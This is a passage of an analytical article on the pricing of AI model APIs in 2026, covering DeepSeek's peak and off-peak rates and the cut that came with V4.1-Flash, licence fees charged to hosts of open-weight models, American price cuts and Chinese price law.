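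DeepSeek soon shortened the peak period. From 23 August it charged off-peak prices all weekend, 钛媒体 reported, so the peak price applied on only one Saturday. This cut peak hours from 49 to 35 a week, or 21% of the week. In September DeepSeek confirmed that public holidays were off-peak too, according to 金融界. It probably had spare capacity on those days, and so had little reason to discourage use.

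Some outside evidence suggests that DeepSeek was short of capacity at other times. APIYI's *DeepSeek Moves to Peak/Off-Peak Billing* (2026) says that the reseller covers DeepSeek's capacity shortfalls by sending requests to Alibaba Cloud or BytePlus, ByteDance's cloud for customers outside China. Both charged more than DeepSeek, so APIYI charged its customers the peak price at all hours, which left them no reason to move their work to the night. The arrangement also earned ByteDance some revenue from requests DeepSeek could not handle.

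A shortage during Chinese office hours does not explain why V4-Flash's output price more than doubled off-peak. DeepSeek may have thought its models were worth more. It released the finished version of V4-Pro on the day of the notice. 吕 reports that this version scored 62.7 on the software engineering test DeepSWE, up from 12.8 for the preview.

DeepSeek also had new reasons to increase its income. According to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026), the company was raising a large amount of money and preparing to list its shares. Rai notes that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, would have to consider investors' expectations for the first time while paying for expensive infrastructure. DeepSeek said only that it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably". It was probably not losing money on its API at the old prices, given its reported gross margin of 82.9%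 for the first seven months of the year.

### The September price cut

Part of the increase lasted less than four weeks. On 10 September DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with the cheaper V4.1-Flash. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek宣布下调Flash系列API价格，最高降幅60%* (2026) lists cuts of 60% for cached input, 33% for new input and 11% for output. The peak price remained twice the off-peak price.

Each price cut roughly matches what DeepSeek saved. According to the Chinese version of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the new model's cache needs a quarter as much of the chips' fast memory and an eighth as much disk space as the previous generation's. Cached input therefore became much cheaper to provide. The new model uses 8 billion parameters per token of new input, down from 13 billion. It uses 16 billion per token of output, slightly more than before, which may be why DeepSeek hardly reduced the output price.

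Customers' bills therefore depend on how much text the model writes. The table compares the sample request, which is mostly cached input, with an example from 金融界 that has far more output. The 金融界 example has one million input tokens (80% cached) and 200,000 output tokens.

| DeepSeek's Flash model | Sample request (yuan) | Job with more output (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| July | 0.010 | 0.62 |
| August, off-peak | 0.017 | 1.24 |
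| August, peak | 0.034 | 2.48 |
| September, off-peak | 0.011 | 1.02 |
| September, peak | 0.023 | 2.03 |

After the September cut, the sample request cost about 11% more off-peak than in July. The job with more output cost 65% more off-peak and more than three times as much at peak times. But V4.1-Flash is a better model than V4-Flash, so some customers may get more for the higher price.

DeepSeek also planned to stop selling V4-Pro. From 14 September it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash and charge Flash prices until it released a V4.1-Pro, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. That would cut the off-peak price by 78% for new input and 70% for output. DeepSeek said the cheaper model was better overall in tests. Some developers said DeepSeek should not make that decision for its users, according to 财新网's *DeepSeek发V4.1-Flash取代V4-Pro 价格下调* (2026). Customers that have tested their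 software with one model may not want to switch to another, even at a lower price.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek fully carried out this plan. An automatically generated item on 金融界 still listed separate V4-Pro prices on 19 September. The August version of V4-Pro was available on the marketplace OpenRouter at DeepSeek's August off-peak price until 1 November, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek raises OpenRouter prices on three V4 models* (2026). However, a host other than DeepSeek could have been charging that price.

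### Charging companies that host open-weight models

DeepSeek cannot raise prices very far without losing customers to companies that host the same model. Franzen (2026) explains in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Four weeks after the release, 31 providers were selling the model, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

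One of them, Morph, charged $0.023 per million tokens for new input, $0.01 for cached input and $0.424 for output. At those prices, the sample request costs about half of what DeepSeek's API charges off-peak and a quarter of what it charges at peak times. But Morph was less dependable, with 97.1% uptime, or about 21 hours of outages in a month.

Hosts also kept selling DeepSeek's older models. On 4 December, V4-Flash was available on OpenRouter for $0.045 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026). The headline attributes the cut to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek had retired the model in September, so other hosts presumably set the price. Customers could still buy V4-Flash for less than DeepSeek had charged in July. The April version of V4-Pro, by contrast, cost $0.89 for input and $1.51 for output,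 about 2 and 1.7 times DeepSeek's July prices. Other hosts may not have been able to run the larger model as cheaply as DeepSeek.

Moonshot's licence lets it recover some of this money by claiming up to 30% of large hosts' revenue from Kimi K3. Xinhua calls the licence tiered because it lets organisations with small or medium-sized computing resources run the model themselves but restricts large cloud companies.

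The licence also limits how far hosts can undercut Moonshot. A host that pays 30% of its sales keeps 70 cents of every dollar, so it must charge 43% more to keep as much as a host that pays nothing. But the fees may bring in little money. Moonshot's annualised revenue in June was about 2 billion yuan, or $294 million. Even at the maximum share, hosts would have to sell about $98 million of Kimi K3 a year for the fees to raise that revenue by a tenth.

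Alibaba reportedly planned a similar arrangement for Qwen3.8-Max. 吕 refers to large commercial users in general, so the rule could also cover companies that build the model into their own products. The percentage was still under discussion when Alibaba released the weights on 13 August.

The brokerage China Securities thinks combining open weights with commercial licences could help developers recover their costs. It suggests watching how many people run the models themselves, how much they use the API and how many become paying customers. A licence fee could discourage hosts from offering a model, and the developer would then lose some of the publicity that open weights bring.

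### Falling prices in America

In the United States, by contrast, OpenAI cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% and that of the larger GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, according to *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026). Anthropic dropped a plan to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5. Xinhua describes OpenAI's cut as the largest in the company's history. It also reports an industry view that the cut was more than a promotion, and that OpenAI was using its scale to put pressure on competitors that rent their computing power and are not yet profitable.

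Some of the American discounts were temporary. According to *The Token Price Became a Timetable* (paddo, 2026), OpenAI offered 50% off its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, through two resellers and then lowered its own list price for exactly three months. The list price cut would have ended in late November.

These changes removed much of DeepSeek's price advantage over OpenAI's smallest model. In early August a benchmark task cost $0.03 on V4-Flash and $0.05 on GPT-5.6 Luna. At the prices DeepSeek introduced on 17 August, the same task would have cost roughly $0.05 to $0.08 off-peak and $0.09 to $0.15 at peak times. A customer outside China could therefore pay less for Luna, which had scored one point higher on the same index.

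More expensive American models faced more competition from Chinese ones. Liu notes that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens, less than half the $10 Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 5. One entrepreneur in Los Angeles told Liu that GLM-5.2 was as good as Claude for about 70% of his daily work. Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese. Users still spent more on American models than on Chinese ones, which led in spending for only seven of nearly 30 types of task.

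The research firm Silicon Data tracks what customers spend per million tokens. 吕 reports that this figure had fallen from $3.07 for closed models and risen from $0.66 for open-weight models. An index like this is usually total spending divided by the number of tokens, so the average price customers pay can change even if no company changes its prices.

Suppose customers use 9 million tokens of a model that costs $0.50 per million and 1 million tokens of one that costs $3. They spend $7.50, an average of $0.75 per million. If they move 2 million tokens from the cheaper model to the more expensive one, the average rises to $1.25, even though neither price has changed.

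A shift towards better and more expensive open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, could explain the rise in Silicon Data's figure. 吕 attributes the rise to a large increase in users and uses, which pushed up the overall cost. More use raises the total bill, but it raises the average only if the additional use is of more expensive models or types of token. DeepSeek's price increase cannot be the cause, because 吕 published the figures four days before the increase took effect.

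### The legal limit on low prices

China's Price Law bans companies from selling below cost to drive out competitors. This would be hard to prove against a seller with a positive gross margin, and UBS estimated that Chinese providers earned 20% to 40% on their APIs. It could be easier to prove against free chatbots, depending on which costs a regulator counted. There is no sign that regulators prompted the August increase. DeepSeek attributed it to the allocation of resources, and neither Bloomberg nor Xinhua mentioned official pressure when reporting the new prices.

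### Prices in late 2026

By late November, DeepSeek's off-peak prices had apparently not changed since September. On 26 November, V4.1-Flash cost $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output on OpenRouter, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026). These prices matched DeepSeek's own off-peak prices in September. OpenRouter prices are only a rough guide, though, because they can jump within days. On 24 November, the same model had cost $0.03 for input and $0.20 for output.

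The table gives the latest dated list prices in yuan per million tokens. Only DeepSeek's row has a source from as late as November, so the other companies may have changed their prices since.

| Seller and model | New input | Cached input | Output | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak | 1 | 0.02 | 4 | September, matched on OpenRouter in November |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, peak | 2 | 0.04 | 8 | September |
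| ByteDance Doubao 2.1 Pro | 6 | 1.2 | 30 | 30 October |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | 12 | 1.5 | 36 | August |
| Zhipu GLM-5.2 | – | – | About 30 ($4.40) | 30 August |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is not in the table, but in early August its cost per benchmark task was between those of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max.

DeepSeek also made its API cheaper for some agents in November. DoNews reports that from 18 November, DeepSeek stopped charging separately for web searches and page fetches. Customers still pay for the tokens, and a long web page can add thousands to a request.

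At these prices, the sample request costs about ten times as much on Doubao 2.1 Pro as on V4.1-Flash off-peak, and five times as much at peak. In July it cost 11 times as much on Doubao as on V4-Flash at any hour. DeepSeek's changes therefore gave ByteDance lasting relief from price pressure mainly during Chinese office hours.
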